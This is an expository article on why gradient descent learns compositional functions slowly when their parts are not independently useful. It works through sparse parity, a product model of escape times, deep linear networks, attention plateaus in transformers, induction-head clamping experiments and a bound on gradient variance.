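# Why gradient descent struggles to learn compositional functions whose parts are not useful on their own

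## Composite functions, training signal and partial usefulness

A compositional function applies simpler functions in sequence, each to the result of the one before, as in $h(g(f(x)))$. For example, to find the telephone number of a friend's doctor, you first look up who the doctor is, then use the doctor's name to look up the number. The simpler functions are the *parts* of the composition, and a piece of a neural network that computes one of them is also called a part. Neural networks learn by many small adjustments, each of which has to improve the output a little right away. This works well when every part improves the output by itself, but badly, and sometimes not at all, when the parts don't help until all of them are in place.

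Nearly every function worth computing is compositional. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, represent a compositional function as a graph, with the inputs at the leaves and one small function at each inner node. They prove that every function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time (time that grows as a fixed power of the input's length) has a graph of moderate size whose nodes each read only a few values. The proof turns the program into a circuit of simple gates. Some of these functions are easy to learn and others look hopeless, so it makes little sense to ask whether networks can learn compositional functions in general.

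A neural network is itself a composition of layers. Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021), in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks*, write each layer as $\sigma(Wz+b)$. The layer multiplies its input vector $z$ by a weight matrix $W$, adds a vector $b$ and applies a fixed nonlinear function $\sigma$ to every entry. $\sigma$ is often the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. We write $\theta$ for all the adjustable numbers and $f_\theta(x)$ for the network's output. The loss measures how far the output is from the correct label $y$; the squared loss, for instance, is the average $L(\theta)=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(f_\theta(x)-y)^2]$. The gradient $\nabla L$ lists how fast the loss changes with each number in $\theta$, and gradient descent repeatedly takes a small step in the opposite direction, $\theta_t=\theta_{t-1}-\eta\nabla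 L(\theta_{t-1})$, where $\eta$ is the step size.

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the version generally used, works the same way but uses less data per step. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) describes the simplest form, in which each step draws one random example, computes the gradient of the loss on that example alone, and subtracts $\eta$ times that gradient from the weights. Individual steps are noisy, but on average they follow the full gradient.

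Gradient descent is local, in that each step depends only on how the loss responds to tiny changes in the current weights. *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017) counts this among the main deficiencies of deep learning, because the goal is global. A large rearrangement of the weights might bring the loss to zero, but it doesn't affect the step unless the first small movement toward it already lowers the loss. Natural selection works under a similar restriction, with fitness in place of the loss. The *training signal* is the information in the gradient about which change leads toward the target function.

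A part is *independently useful* if it lowers the loss before the other parts exist. To test this with the squared loss, suppose the network's output is zero everywhere and one of its units computes a feature $\phi(x)$ of the input. Giving that feature a small weight $a$ in the output makes the loss $\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[(y-a\phi(x))^2]$. The derivative at $a=0$ is $-\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]$, the negative of the average product of feature and label. When both have mean zero, as they do below, this average product is proportional to their correlation. If the average product is zero, gradient descent leaves $a$ at zero, even if the unit computes its part perfectly.

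### The smallest example

Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are each $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and the label is their product. This gives four equally likely cases. The last column shows a modified label, which is the original label plus $x_1$.

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | $y=x_1x_2$ | $y'=x_1+x_1x_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $+1$ | $+1$ | $+1$ | $+2$ |
| $+1$ | $-1$ | $-1$ | $0$ |
| $-1$ | $+1$ | $-1$ | $-2$ |
| $-1$ | $-1$ | $+1$ | $0$ |

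The product of the first and third columns averages to $(1-1+1-1)/4=0$, and the product of the second and third also averages to zero. A learner given only $x_1$ or only $x_2$ predicts $y$ no better than one given neither, although the two bits together determine the label completely. The loss of a predictor $ax_1+bx_2$ is $\tfrac12(1+a^2+b^2)$, so any nonzero weight on either bit increases the loss.

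With the modified label, the first column gives $(2+0+2+0)/4=1$. The gradient on $a$ is now $-1$ at $a=0$, so gradient descent starts learning $x_1$ immediately, and moving $a$ from 0 to 1 cuts the loss from 1 to $\tfrac12$. The second input still has zero correlation with $y'$, but a hidden unit that responds to $x_1$ can help the network learn the harder term. Take a ReLU unit with input $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and suppose the output already accounts for $x_1$, so that the remaining error is $x_1x_2$. When $w_2=0$, the gradient on $w_2$ is proportional to the average of $x_1\,\sigma'(w_1x_1)$, where $\sigma'$ is the slope of the ReLU. If the unit does not yet respond to $x_1$, the slope is the same in every case and the average is zero. Once $w_1$ is positive, the slope is 1 for $x_1=+1$ and 0 for $x_1=-1$, so the average is $\tfrac12$ and gradient descent can begin to learn from $x_2$.

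The same calculation shows why two bits are not hard to learn in practice, even when the label is their plain product. Training starts from random weights, so some units respond to $x_1$ by chance. These chance responses help less as the product gets longer. Dandi, Vilucchio and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* that, in a representation with $m$ degrees of freedom, a random starting direction has a squared overlap of about $m^{-k}$ with a given pattern that jointly involves $k$ of those degrees of freedom.

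*The staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2021) reports a longer version of this comparison, with targets that depend on ten of 30 inputs. One target was the product of all ten, and the other was the sum $x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots$ up to that same product. The same five-layer network with the same settings learned the sum to near-zero error but made no progress on the product alone. The gap is less surprising given the number of candidates in each case. There are about 30 million ways to choose ten inputs out of 30, but a search that can confirm each input as it goes needs at most $30+29+\dots+21=255$ tries.

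### Representing, learning and generalising

A network may still be able to compute the product. People often confuse three separate questions: whether some setting of the weights computes a function, whether training arrives at such a setting, and whether the result holds on inputs outside the training data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) presents a separate body of theory for each question, with its own assumptions.

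Deep networks can represent compositional functions compactly. According to a theorem that Danhofer and colleagues restate, a network with a single hidden layer may need on the order of $\epsilon^{-d}$ parameters to approximate a compositional function of $d$ inputs to within $\epsilon$, while a deep network laid out like the function's graph needs on the order of $d\epsilon^{-2}$. For ten inputs and $\epsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, that is ten billion parameters compared with a thousand. But Danhofer and colleagues stress that a compact representation does not guarantee that a function can be learned. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, there are small circuits that no efficient algorithm can learn from input-output pairs.

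*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* shows experimentally that gradient descent can fail to learn a function that the network can represent. The task was to compute the product of an unknown subset of $d$ inputs, and the network had one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, which is provably enough for every possible subset. Accuracy after a fixed amount of training fell as $d$ grew, and at around $d=30$ the network did no better than guessing. Adding depth does not generally solve the problem. Malach and colleagues prove, under technical assumptions, that gradient descent on a deep network can only learn targets that a three-layer network can approximate at least slightly better than a trivial guess, even though deep networks can represent far more functions.

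When generalisation fails, by contrast, the loss on the training examples falls while the loss on fresh ones stays high. The analysis by Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues concerns the gradient of the expected loss, which a learner with unlimited fresh data would follow, so a shortage of examples cannot explain the failure it describes. With a finite data set the two failures can look alike, because a large network may memorise the labels without finding the rule behind them. In that case, the missing training signal causes the poor test score.

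### Slow gradients and uninformative gradients

Training can stall because the gradient points in the right direction but is tiny, or because it is almost the same whatever the target function is. These two problems need different remedies.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give an example where gradient descent is slow even though the gradient contains the information it needs. The input is a curve made of straight pieces, sampled at $n=100$ points, and the network must output where the slope changes and by how much. A single linear layer can do this exactly, and the loss is convex with a single minimum, so gradient descent is sure to reach it. It takes a very long time because the loss curves far more sharply in some directions than in others. The step has to be small enough for the direction of highest curvature, which makes it much too small for the direction of lowest curvature. The ratio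 of these two curvatures grows at least as fast as $n^{3.5}$. A convolutional layer, which applies one small filter along the whole curve, reduces the ratio to order $n^3$, and rescaling the inputs as well makes the number of steps independent of $n$.

Deep linear networks, which omit $\sigma$, show a milder form of the same effect. The time they take to learn each component of the data depends on how strong that component is, so they learn weak components late but still learn them. *A Spectral Theory of Compositional Learning* (2026) builds on this result.

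In the uninformative case, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues measure the training signal by how much the gradient at fixed weights varies across the functions that the target might have been. This variance is $\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla F_h-\mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}\|^2$, where $F_h$ is the expected loss when $h$ is the target. If it is close to zero, every candidate produces practically the same step, so the step carries almost no information about which candidate is the true target. The step need not be small, and the loss may even fall at first, since shrinking a random initial output toward zero reduces the squared error for any of these targets. For products of unknown subsets of the inputs, the variance shrinks exponentially with the number of inputs.

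A longer run or a better optimiser can fix slow learning. If the gradient is uninformative, though, scaling it up only amplifies what all the candidate functions have in common, so training needs a different target, different data, or labels for the intermediate steps.

In practice, a very weak training signal is hard to distinguish from no signal, because training estimates the gradient from finite samples and stores it with finite precision. In the model of Dandi and colleagues, a feature becomes learnable only when its correlation with the label rises above a noise floor, which falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of examples. Below that floor, a correct but weak signal is no more useful than none. Both cases also produce a plateau in the loss curve, a stretch of training in which the loss hardly falls. A sudden drop afterwards shows that there was some signal, but a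 plateau that has not ended yet is compatible with either case.

### The recurring tasks and models

Parity is the task of saying whether the number of "on" bits in some set is odd or even. With bits written as $\pm1$, it is their product, so the two-bit example is the smallest parity. In $k$-sparse parity, only $k$ of the $n$ input bits count, and the task is hard because the learner does not know which. A parity over a known set is easy. Wies and colleagues treat parity as a composition by multiplying the relevant bits in pairs, then the results in pairs, and so on up a tree. This structure is arguably optional, because a shallow network can also represent the function. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) shows that SGD with small enough batches and a carefully constructed starting point can learn parities efficiently, so the failures concern ordinary networks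 from ordinary starting points.

The transformer is the network behind today's language models. It takes a sequence of vectors, one for each piece of text, and passes it through a stack of attention layers (standard versions put other layers in between). In an attention layer, each position computes a score for every position it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and adds the weighted average of those positions' contents to its own vector. When nearly all the weight falls on one position, the layer performs a look-up of that position's contents.

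A $k$-hop task chains $k$ look-ups. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (Wang, Nichani and colleagues, 2025) repeats a two-hop example. John plays football, and the football game is on Sunday, so on what day does John play? In a harder variant, the text says only that John plays quarterback, and the model must supply the link from quarterback to football from its weights. The formal version alternates $k$ permutations of $N$ items given in the input with $k$ hidden permutations that the model must learn. A transformer with $\log_2 k+1$ layers can represent this task, so sixteen hops take five layers, because each layer after the first joins two chains of equal length into one twice as long. Unlike parity, tasks of this type are thought to need that depth. As with parity, according to the paper's informal account, partial solutions are uncorrelated with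 the answer. Getting from John to football does not narrow down the day until the model can also do the second look-up.

In chain of thought, a language model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Wies and colleagues train a model on sequences that contain the input, the correct result of each sub-task and the final answer, in that order, and the model learns to predict each entry from those before it. Each part therefore has its own label and becomes useful by itself. At test time the model has to rely on its own intermediate results. A model can also learn from a reward for the final answer only, with no labels on the steps. For this case, *When Is Compositional Reasoning Learnable from Verifiable Rewards?* (2026) finds that learning is efficient when partly correct chains already raise the chance of reward, but may take exponential time when they do not.

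Danhofer and colleagues take the practical success of deep networks as a hint that real problems often have enough structure to avoid the worst cases. This is a conjecture about real problems, so results on parity cannot test it. The evidence has to establish how much more data and training time gradient descent needs for each part that is not useful on its own, and how much partial reward is enough to reduce those requirements.

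## Why each part's gradient depends on the other parts

In a composition, the gradient that reaches one part is a product, and the other parts supply most of its factors. The chain rule of calculus makes this explicit. If $\theta_f$ is an adjustable number inside $f$, and each function returns a single number, then

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial\theta_f}\,h(g(f(x)))=h'(g(f(x)))\cdot g'(f(x))\cdot\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial\theta_f}.$$

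If $h$ does not yet respond to its input, $h'$ is zero and $f$ receives no gradient, whether $f$ is nearly right or completely wrong. In turn, $h$ can only learn from the output of $f$ and $g$, and if that output is unrelated to $x$, the best $h$ can do is return a constant.

### Escape times in a product model

The simplest model of this replaces each part by one number $w_i$, which is 0 when the part is missing and grows as the part improves. The task is to make the product equal to 1:

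$$L=\tfrac12\,(1-w_1w_2\cdots w_k)^2,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}=-(1-w_1w_2\cdots w_k)\prod_{j\neq i}w_j .$$

The gradient on each number is multiplied by all the other numbers. With three parts, if $w_2$ and $w_3$ are both 0.1, the gradient on $w_1$ is about a hundredth of what it would be if those two parts were fully learned. If any two of the numbers are exactly zero, every gradient is zero and gradient descent never moves. This is a saddle point, where the surface is flat but changing the numbers together by a larger amount would lower the loss.

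Training normally starts near the saddle point, not on it. To see how long the escape takes, let all $k$ numbers start at the same small value $\epsilon$, and make the steps so small that training becomes a smooth motion in time (the number of steps multiplied by the step size). By symmetry the numbers stay equal, and their common value $w$ obeys

$$\frac{dw}{dt}=(1-w^k)\,w^{k-1}\approx w^{k-1},$$

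where the approximation holds while the product $w^k$ is far below 1. Dividing by $w^{k-1}$ and integrating from $\epsilon$ to 1 gives the approximate escape time:

$$t\approx\int_\epsilon^1\frac{dw}{w^{k-1}}=\begin{cases}\ln(1/\epsilon), & k=2,\\[4pt] \dfrac{\epsilon^{-(k-2)}-1}{k-2}, & k\ge 3.\end{cases}$$

| Parts $k$ | Start at 0.01 | Start at 0.1 | Start at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 0.7 |
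| 3 | 99 | 9 | 1 |
| 4 | 5,000 | 50 | 1.5 |
| 5 | 333,000 | 333 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 25 million | 2,500 | 3.8 |

A single part has no such delay, because $dw/dt=1-w$ is largest at the start. When the weights start at 0.1, going from two parts to three makes the wait about four times longer, and each added part multiplies the wait by a factor that approaches ten as $k$ grows. At a step size of 0.01, the 2,500 time units for six parts take 250,000 steps.

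Most of that time passes while the numbers are still small. If six parts start at 0.1, they take about 94 per cent of the escape time to double to 0.2. Over the same period the loss falls by roughly a hundredth of one per cent, so the loss curve looks flat even though every part has doubled. As long as the product is positive, the gradient points in the right direction throughout, so the model illustrates slow learning and not the separate problem of an uninformative gradient.

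### Deep linear networks and larger starting weights

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, derived the same equations for deep linear networks. Without the nonlinear function $\sigma$, a stack of layers cannot compute anything that a single matrix could not, so any change in training that comes with depth must come from the composition itself. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) still relies on these networks for that reason. If the inputs are uncorrelated and have unit variance, and $\Sigma$ holds the correlations between inputs and desired outputs, layer $l$ of $k$ changes according to

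$$\tau\frac{dW_l}{dt}=(W_k\cdots W_{l+1})^{\top}\,\big[\Sigma-W_k\cdots W_1\big]\,(W_{l-1}\cdots W_1)^{\top},$$

where $\tau$ is one over the learning rate. The bracket is the remaining error. The later layers multiply it on one side and the earlier layers multiply it on the other, as in the scalar model.

When the starting matrices line up with one another and with the task, the problem splits into independent components. A component of strength $s$ has one number per layer, and these numbers follow gradient descent on $\tfrac12(s-a_1a_2\cdots a_k)^2$, which for $s=1$ is the product model. Their product $u$ obeys $\tau\,du/dt=k\,u^{2-2/k}(s-u)$. With two weight matrices the solution is

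$$u(t)=\frac{s\,e^{2st/\tau}}{e^{2st/\tau}-1+s/u_0},$$

an S-shaped curve that stays near its small starting value $u_0$ for a long time and then rises quickly to $s$. For $s=\tau=1$ and both numbers starting at 0.1, $u$ reaches one half at $t=2.30$, which agrees with the table. Saxe and colleagues compared the curve with simulations from small random weights, where the components do interact, and it remained a reasonable approximation. It also fitted a network with nonlinear units trained on the same data, though they expect that agreement to depend on the problem.

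The differences $a_i^2-a_j^2$ stay constant during training, so all the squares change by the same amount. If the starting numbers have a negative product, as they do in half of all random starts, the squares shrink until the number closest to zero changes sign. The product is then positive, and the squares begin to grow. If the numbers start at nearly the same size, they are all close to zero when the sign changes, which puts the network almost on the saddle point and makes growth take much longer to begin.

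Saxe and colleagues also concluded that even an infinitely deep network learns only a finite amount more slowly than a shallow one. They trained linear networks of 3 to 100 layers on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, with the best learning rate for each depth, and the learning time levelled off as depth grew. This seems to contradict the table, which holds each starting *factor* fixed, so that the product shrinks exponentially with $k$. But their networks all started with the same *product*, 0.001. Spread over 99 weight matrices, that is about 0.93 per matrix, so every layer started close to its final value.

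So how much depth slows learning depends on how strong the untrained layers are. Learning time on MNIST grew with depth when the layers started with ordinary random weights, scaled so that signals keep their average size. Even with this scaling, a product of many random matrices stretches a few directions enormously and shrinks almost all others toward zero. Random orthogonal matrices preserve all lengths, and learning time no longer depended on depth when the layers started with them. At the six or so layers common in applications in 2013, the gap between the two methods was modest.

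Larger starting weights thus move a network toward the right of the table, where extra parts add far less training time. With starting weights of 0.5, six parts take about five times as long to learn as two, compared with about a thousand times as long with starting weights of 0.1. This works in a linear network because each layer mainly has to pass a signal on, which a well-scaled random layer already does. Larger weights help less when a layer has to compare two things or look something up, because those tasks need particular weights, and scaling up random weights does not bring them much closer to those.

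### A two-step task with one supervised answer

*Eureka-Moments in Transformers* (Hoffmann, Schrodi and colleagues, 2024) introduces an image task that requires such a comparison. Each image has four quadrants. The top-left and bottom-right quadrants hold handwritten digits, each a 1 or a 2, and the other two hold pictures of clothing. The correct answer is the class of the top-right picture if the digits match and the class of the bottom-left picture if they differ. The loss depends only on the final class, and no label indicates whether the digits match or even that they matter.

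A network that classifies clothing well but picks one of the two pictures at random gets 40 to 55 per cent right, depending on how hard the pictures are. Perfect classification would give 55 per cent, because half the picks are correct and, with ten classes, a wrong pick still has the right class about one time in ten. Classifying clothing is therefore useful on its own. Comparing the digits helps only once the network can classify the picture they select. Knowing just one digit doesn't help either, because the comparison is a two-bit parity in which the product of the digits, written as $\pm1$, determines which picture counts.

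Hoffmann and colleagues trained a vision transformer, which treats small patches of the image as its sequence. It learned early to classify clothing, stayed at that partial solution for many epochs (passes through the training data), and then either improved suddenly or never improved. To locate the fault, they trained simple linear classifiers on the network's internal vectors. In failed runs, these classifiers could still distinguish a 1 from a 2 in every layer, but they could not identify the correct picture. The network had represented both digits without comparing them, and its attention layers gave the digits very little weight.

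The reason lies in how attention layers learn where to look. The receiving position produces a *query* vector and every candidate position produces a *key* vector, each through its own weight matrix, and the score $s_j$ of position $j$ is the inner product of the two. A function called the softmax turns scores into weights, $p_j=e^{s_j/\tau}/\sum_m e^{s_m/\tau}$, where $\tau$ now stands for a temperature that makes the weights more even when it is high and more concentrated when it is low. A third matrix determines the *value*, the content that each position passes on. Differentiating through the softmax gives

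$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial s_j}=\frac{p_j}{\tau}\Big(g_j-\sum_m p_m g_m\Big),\qquad g_j=\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_j}.$$

The same product problem occurs within a single layer. $p_j$ is small when the digits receive little weight. If later layers don't use the digits, giving them more weight would hardly change the loss, so the bracketed term has no useful signal either. Hoffmann and colleagues found that gradients on the first layer's key and query matrices were about three to ten times smaller than those on its value matrix. Most of the key matrix's gradient came from the clothing, and this gradient further improved the recognition of clothing but did little to move attention to the digits.

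They then changed the softmax while keeping the task the same. Their most effective change, normalised attention, divides the scores by their standard deviation when it is below the default temperature, which amplifies small differences between scores. They also ran a harder variant of the task, in which the digit and the picture in each row swap places at random.

| Version of the transformer | Successful runs | Average epoch of the jump | Successful runs, harder variant |
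|---|---|---|---|
| Standard attention | 7 of 10 | 207 | 0 of 4 |
| Rescaled gradients | 10 of 10 | 119 | 0 of 4 |
| Low temperature ($\tau=1/3$) | 10 of 10 | 67 | 1 of 4 |
| Normalised attention | 10 of 10 | 28 | 3 of 4 |

A run counted as successful if its accuracy on held-out images passed 70 per cent, which a network guessing at random could not reach. The average epochs cover only successful runs, so the figure of 207 makes standard attention look better than it was. Normalised attention was also far less sensitive to the learning rate. It succeeded in all 36 runs across different schedules, compared with 4 of 36 for standard attention.

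Some standard runs had still not improved after 1,000 epochs. When Hoffmann and colleagues trained for 3,000, however, all four runs under every learning-rate schedule succeeded, so the signal had been weak but present. A ResNet (a convolutional network) with about as many parameters as the transformers learned both steps without a plateau, so the task's two-step structure cannot be what delayed the transformers for hundreds of epochs. The difference is probably that a convolutional network has no attention weights to learn and its fixed connections combine all four quadrants from the start.

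Normalised attention also made the sudden improvement happen earlier in a language model trained on Wikipedia. This result supports the explanation less directly because nobody knows exactly what the steps are in that model.

### Induction heads

Attention layers usually contain several *heads*, each with its own queries, keys and values. An induction head continues a pattern seen earlier in the input. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) uses the sequence A B C A B, in which the next item should be C. Two heads in successive layers produce it together. In the earlier layer, a previous-token head copies information about each item into the position after it, so the position of C also contains a record of B. In the later layer, the induction head at the second B attends to the position with a record of B, which is C's, and copies C to the output.

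The induction head has nothing to match without the copied records, and the records don't affect the output unless a later layer uses them. In ordinary text, the records are probably useful even without an induction head, because the word before the current one helps to predict the next word. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, presume that neither head achieves anything without the other. Their experiments use an artificial task in which the preceding item doesn't help in this way.

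In that task, a small transformer receives two handwritten characters, each followed by a label, and then a new copy of one of the characters, whose label it must predict. The labels come from a set of five and change at random from sequence to sequence, so the network can't memorise them. Accuracy first settled at 50 per cent, above the 20 per cent expected from guessing among all five labels, because the network had learned to answer with one of the two labels in the sequence. Then the loss dropped abruptly as induction heads formed, and accuracy rose to 99.99 per cent.

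Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, observed the same kind of partial solution with 32 possible labels and eight in the input, where choosing a visible label at random raises accuracy from about 3 to 12.5 per cent. In Reddy's minimal model, the attention to labels that accompanies this guessing lowers the loss but is not a step toward the full solution. The model has three adjustable attention strengths: to the previous item, to the matching item, and to labels in general. When the last of these was fixed at zero, the abrupt transition still took place.

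#### Fixing one component while training the rest

If the delay comes from parts waiting for one another, then supplying one of them from the start should shorten it. Singh and colleagues first work this out for a toy model, in which three vectors $a$, $b$ and $c$ have to reproduce the products of three target vectors:

$$L=\tfrac12\sum_{i,j,l}\big(a^*_ib^*_jc^*_l-a_ib_jc_l\big)^2 .$$

The negative gradient on $a$ is $a^*(b^*\!\cdot b)(c^*\!\cdot c)-a\,|b|^2|c|^2$. The first term pulls $a$ toward its target in proportion to how well $b$ and $c$ already line up with their own targets. A random unit vector in 100 dimensions has an overlap of about 0.1 with any given direction, so these factors can be small even when the weights are not. Larger starting vectors help less than in the scalar model, because doubling $b$ and $c$ makes the first term four times larger but makes the second term, which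 shrinks $a$, sixteen times larger.

When all three vectors are trained, the loss plateaus and then drops suddenly. If $c$ is correct from the start, learning is faster but still abrupt. If $b$ and $c$ are both correct, the loss falls smoothly from the first step. These are the cases $k=3$, $2$ and $1$ of the product model.

Singh and colleagues then did the same with the real circuit. Throughout training, they replaced some components' activations with the values a perfect circuit would produce, which they call clamping, and let everything else learn.

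| Component supplied from the start | How the loss behaved |
|---|---|
| None | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 200,000 iterations |
| Attention pattern of one previous-token head | Much the same |
| Complete output of the previous-token head | Plateau, then a drop lasting about 75,000 iterations |
| Copying the label to the output | Short plateau, then a drop lasting about 50,000 iterations |
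| Copying the label, and the previous-token head | Close to a smooth exponential fall |
| Finding the right label | Smooth exponential fall |

Singh and colleagues infer from this that the circuit has three interacting parts: the previous-token head, the matching step, and the copying of the label to the output. Copying can cause its own delay, although earlier work assumed it was easy and concentrated on the first two parts. When Singh and colleagues increased the number of possible labels, copying became slower to learn and the whole circuit formed later. Increasing the number of character classes also delayed the circuit, but because the matching step took longer to learn.

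Clamping can show whether a part is easy to learn once the others are in place, which measurements taken during ordinary training cannot. Reddy tracked the attention patterns of both heads and found that they appeared together at the transition. Under the product model, we would expect this even if each part is easy to learn, because every factor's growth depends on all the others. In the toy model, $a$ also seems to improve abruptly during ordinary training, although it improves smoothly once the other two vectors are in place.

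A trained part also has to fit the parts around it. Singh and colleagues took the first layer of a fully trained network, froze it, and trained a new second layer on top. The second layer learned much faster when both layers came from the same random initialization than when the first layer came from a different one. The frozen layer computed the right result in both cases, but each network stores that result in different directions of its internal vectors, and the second layer has to learn which directions to read.

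Extra heads partly reduce the delay. Each of the eight second-layer heads could learn the task with the others switched off, but more slowly than the full network did. One interpretation is that more heads provide more random starts, and the head that starts closest to a working circuit can end the plateau for the whole network. This fits the finding that the head that learned fastest by itself also became the strongest in the full network.

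### What changes while the loss is flat

The product model implies that parts grow during a plateau even though the loss barely moves. Researchers have also found such hidden progress on sparse parity. Gopalani and Hu (2025), in *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, looked for it in transformers trained on a range of small arithmetic tasks. In the main task, the network reads sixteen numbers and must output the first number unchanged, followed by the sum of each neighbouring pair modulo 17. It receives fresh examples at every step, so memorisation plays no role.

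During the plateau the network already produced the first output correctly, since this only requires copying. For the rest it tended to repeat one number. Within about 50 steps, about 80 per cent of its outputs were equal to the next one, and the internal vectors at different output positions had become almost parallel, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95. The random starting network showed neither pattern, so training had made the outputs more uniform. Between steps 50 and 150 the loss hardly fell, but a growing share of the attention moved to the correct pairs of inputs. The loss dropped suddenly after that.

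Gopalani and Hu also intervened to find out which part was delaying the others. The network learned faster when they multiplied the attention on the correct positions by ten from the start, and the plateau lasted longer when they reduced that attention. They then copied some weights from a trained network and retrained the rest. The plateau disappeared when they used the final attention map, but remained when they used the final embeddings (the vectors that represent the input numbers) or the final feed-forward layer.

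The product model can account for some of this asymmetry. The network used linear attention, which omits the softmax, and its output depends on the product of four matrices: query, key, value and output. Fixing the feed-forward layer still leaves all four to be learned. But the value and output matrices also multiply the layers after them, and the network learned all of these quickly once it had the right queries and keys. Learning which positions to attend to seems harder than the number of factors alone would suggest.

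These experiments deliberately omitted the softmax, and a plateau still formed. Small gradients through the softmax, the explanation that Hoffmann and colleagues gave, can lengthen a plateau but aren't necessary for one to form.

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared softmax and linear attention on the first half of the induction circuit. A single attention layer had to output, at each position, the item from the position before, so the previous-token head had its own label and did not need a second head to be useful. With softmax attention, the solution still jumped from spreading attention evenly to attending one position back, at around 300 training examples. With linear attention, the network first learned to attend evenly to everything and then shifted gradually toward the correct position.

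Their theory gives the most probable attention pattern for a given amount of data. It does not describe the course of training, although networks trained with a standard optimiser showed the same transitions. A single head with its own label can produce a sudden improvement, so such an improvement does not prove that several heads depended on one another to learn.

### Which delays can be engineered away

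If a change to the network shortens a plateau while the task stays the same, the architecture or its starting weights caused at least that much of the delay. For example, orthogonal starting weights remove the delay that depth adds in linear networks, and normalised attention removes most of the plateau in the version of the image task with fixed positions.

*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson et al., 2022) reports the same test on the induction circuit. Ordinary transformers suddenly get better at learning from their input only if they have at least two layers, because the circuit needs two heads in sequence. The researchers changed the keys so that each one mixed in the key of the previous item, which meant the model no longer had to learn a previous-token head. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it earlier. The researchers could supply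 this part because they already knew the task required it, but for most tasks nobody knows which parts are required.

A better optimiser can sometimes succeed without such knowledge. If every step in the scalar product model has the same length, however small the gradient, numbers that start at 0.1 move straight to 1, a distance of $0.9\sqrt{k}$. For six parts this distance is 2.2, whereas the escape time under plain gradient descent is 2,500. Real gradients mix useful and useless directions, and rescaling enlarges both. This may be why rescaled gradients succeeded in every run when the digits had fixed positions and in none when the positions varied. Hoffmann and colleagues attribute the failure to the clothing, which still produced larger gradients than the digits.

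Other delays grow with the size of the task. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) shows that, for a simplified task and a modified transformer, the time before an induction head forms is proportional to the square of the input's length, so doubling the length quadruples the time. Other designs might scale differently. Still, a longer input contains more wrong positions, and some delay in finding the right one seems unavoidable unless the designer builds the answer into the model.

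The parts also remain mutually dependent under all of these changes. Better scaling makes the factors in each gradient larger, but if two parts must both be learned and neither lowers the loss alone, each still multiplies the other's gradient. With the two or three parts in these experiments, the resulting delay was tolerable because the network had, by chance, a weak signal in the right direction that training could amplify. When the expected gradient contains almost no such signal, as with products of many unknown inputs, neither larger starting weights nor normalised attention can provide one.

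## Tasks that give no signal until every part is right

The training signal for a product of many unknown inputs nearly vanishes because different products are uncorrelated. Let each of $n$ inputs be $+1$ or $-1$ at random, and write $\chi_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$ for the parity of the inputs in a set $S$. When two parities are multiplied, every input that occurs in both appears squared and drops out:

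$$\chi_S(x)\,\chi_T(x)=\prod_{i\in S\triangle T}x_i,$$

where $S\triangle T$ contains the inputs that belong to exactly one of the two sets. The result is another parity, so it averages to zero unless $S=T$, in which case it is always 1. Suppose the label depends on six inputs and a learner has found five of them. The product of its guess and the label is then $x_ax_b$, where $x_a$ is the wrong input in the guess and $x_b$ is the missing one, and this averages to zero. A guess with no correct inputs also gives zero. The learner can find out whether a guess is right, but not whether it is close.

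A learner that tests guesses this way has to check the candidates one by one. With 50 inputs, there are 19,600 possible sets of three and 15,890,700 possible sets of six. The difficulty is the computation needed to find the right set, not a shortage of data. Each labelled example rules out about half of the wrong candidates, so 40 examples almost certainly leave only the true set of six.

### A limit on the information in the gradient

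Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Deep Learning*, an earlier version of *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, bound the variance of the gradient across the functions that the target might have been. Let $H$ be a family of $|H|$ possible targets, each with a mean square of at most 1 and any two uncorrelated. Let $p_w(x)$ be the network's output, and let $G^2$ be an upper bound on the mean squared length of its gradient with respect to the weights $w$. At any fixed weights,

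$$\mathbb{E}_h\big\|\nabla F_h-\mathbb{E}_{h'}\nabla F_{h'}\big\|^2\le\frac{G^2}{|H|},$$

where $F_h$ is again the expected loss when $h$ is the target.

For the squared loss, the proof is short. The gradient is $\mathbb{E}[p_w\nabla p_w]-\mathbb{E}[h\,\nabla p_w]$, and only the second term depends on the target. For a single weight $w_j$, this term is the average product of $h$ and $g_j=\partial p_w/\partial w_j$. By Bessel's inequality, the squares of these averages sum to at most $\mathbb{E}[g_j^2]$ over all the uncorrelated targets. Summing over the weights as well gives at most $G^2$, so the squared norm of the second term, averaged over the targets, is at most $G^2/|H|$.

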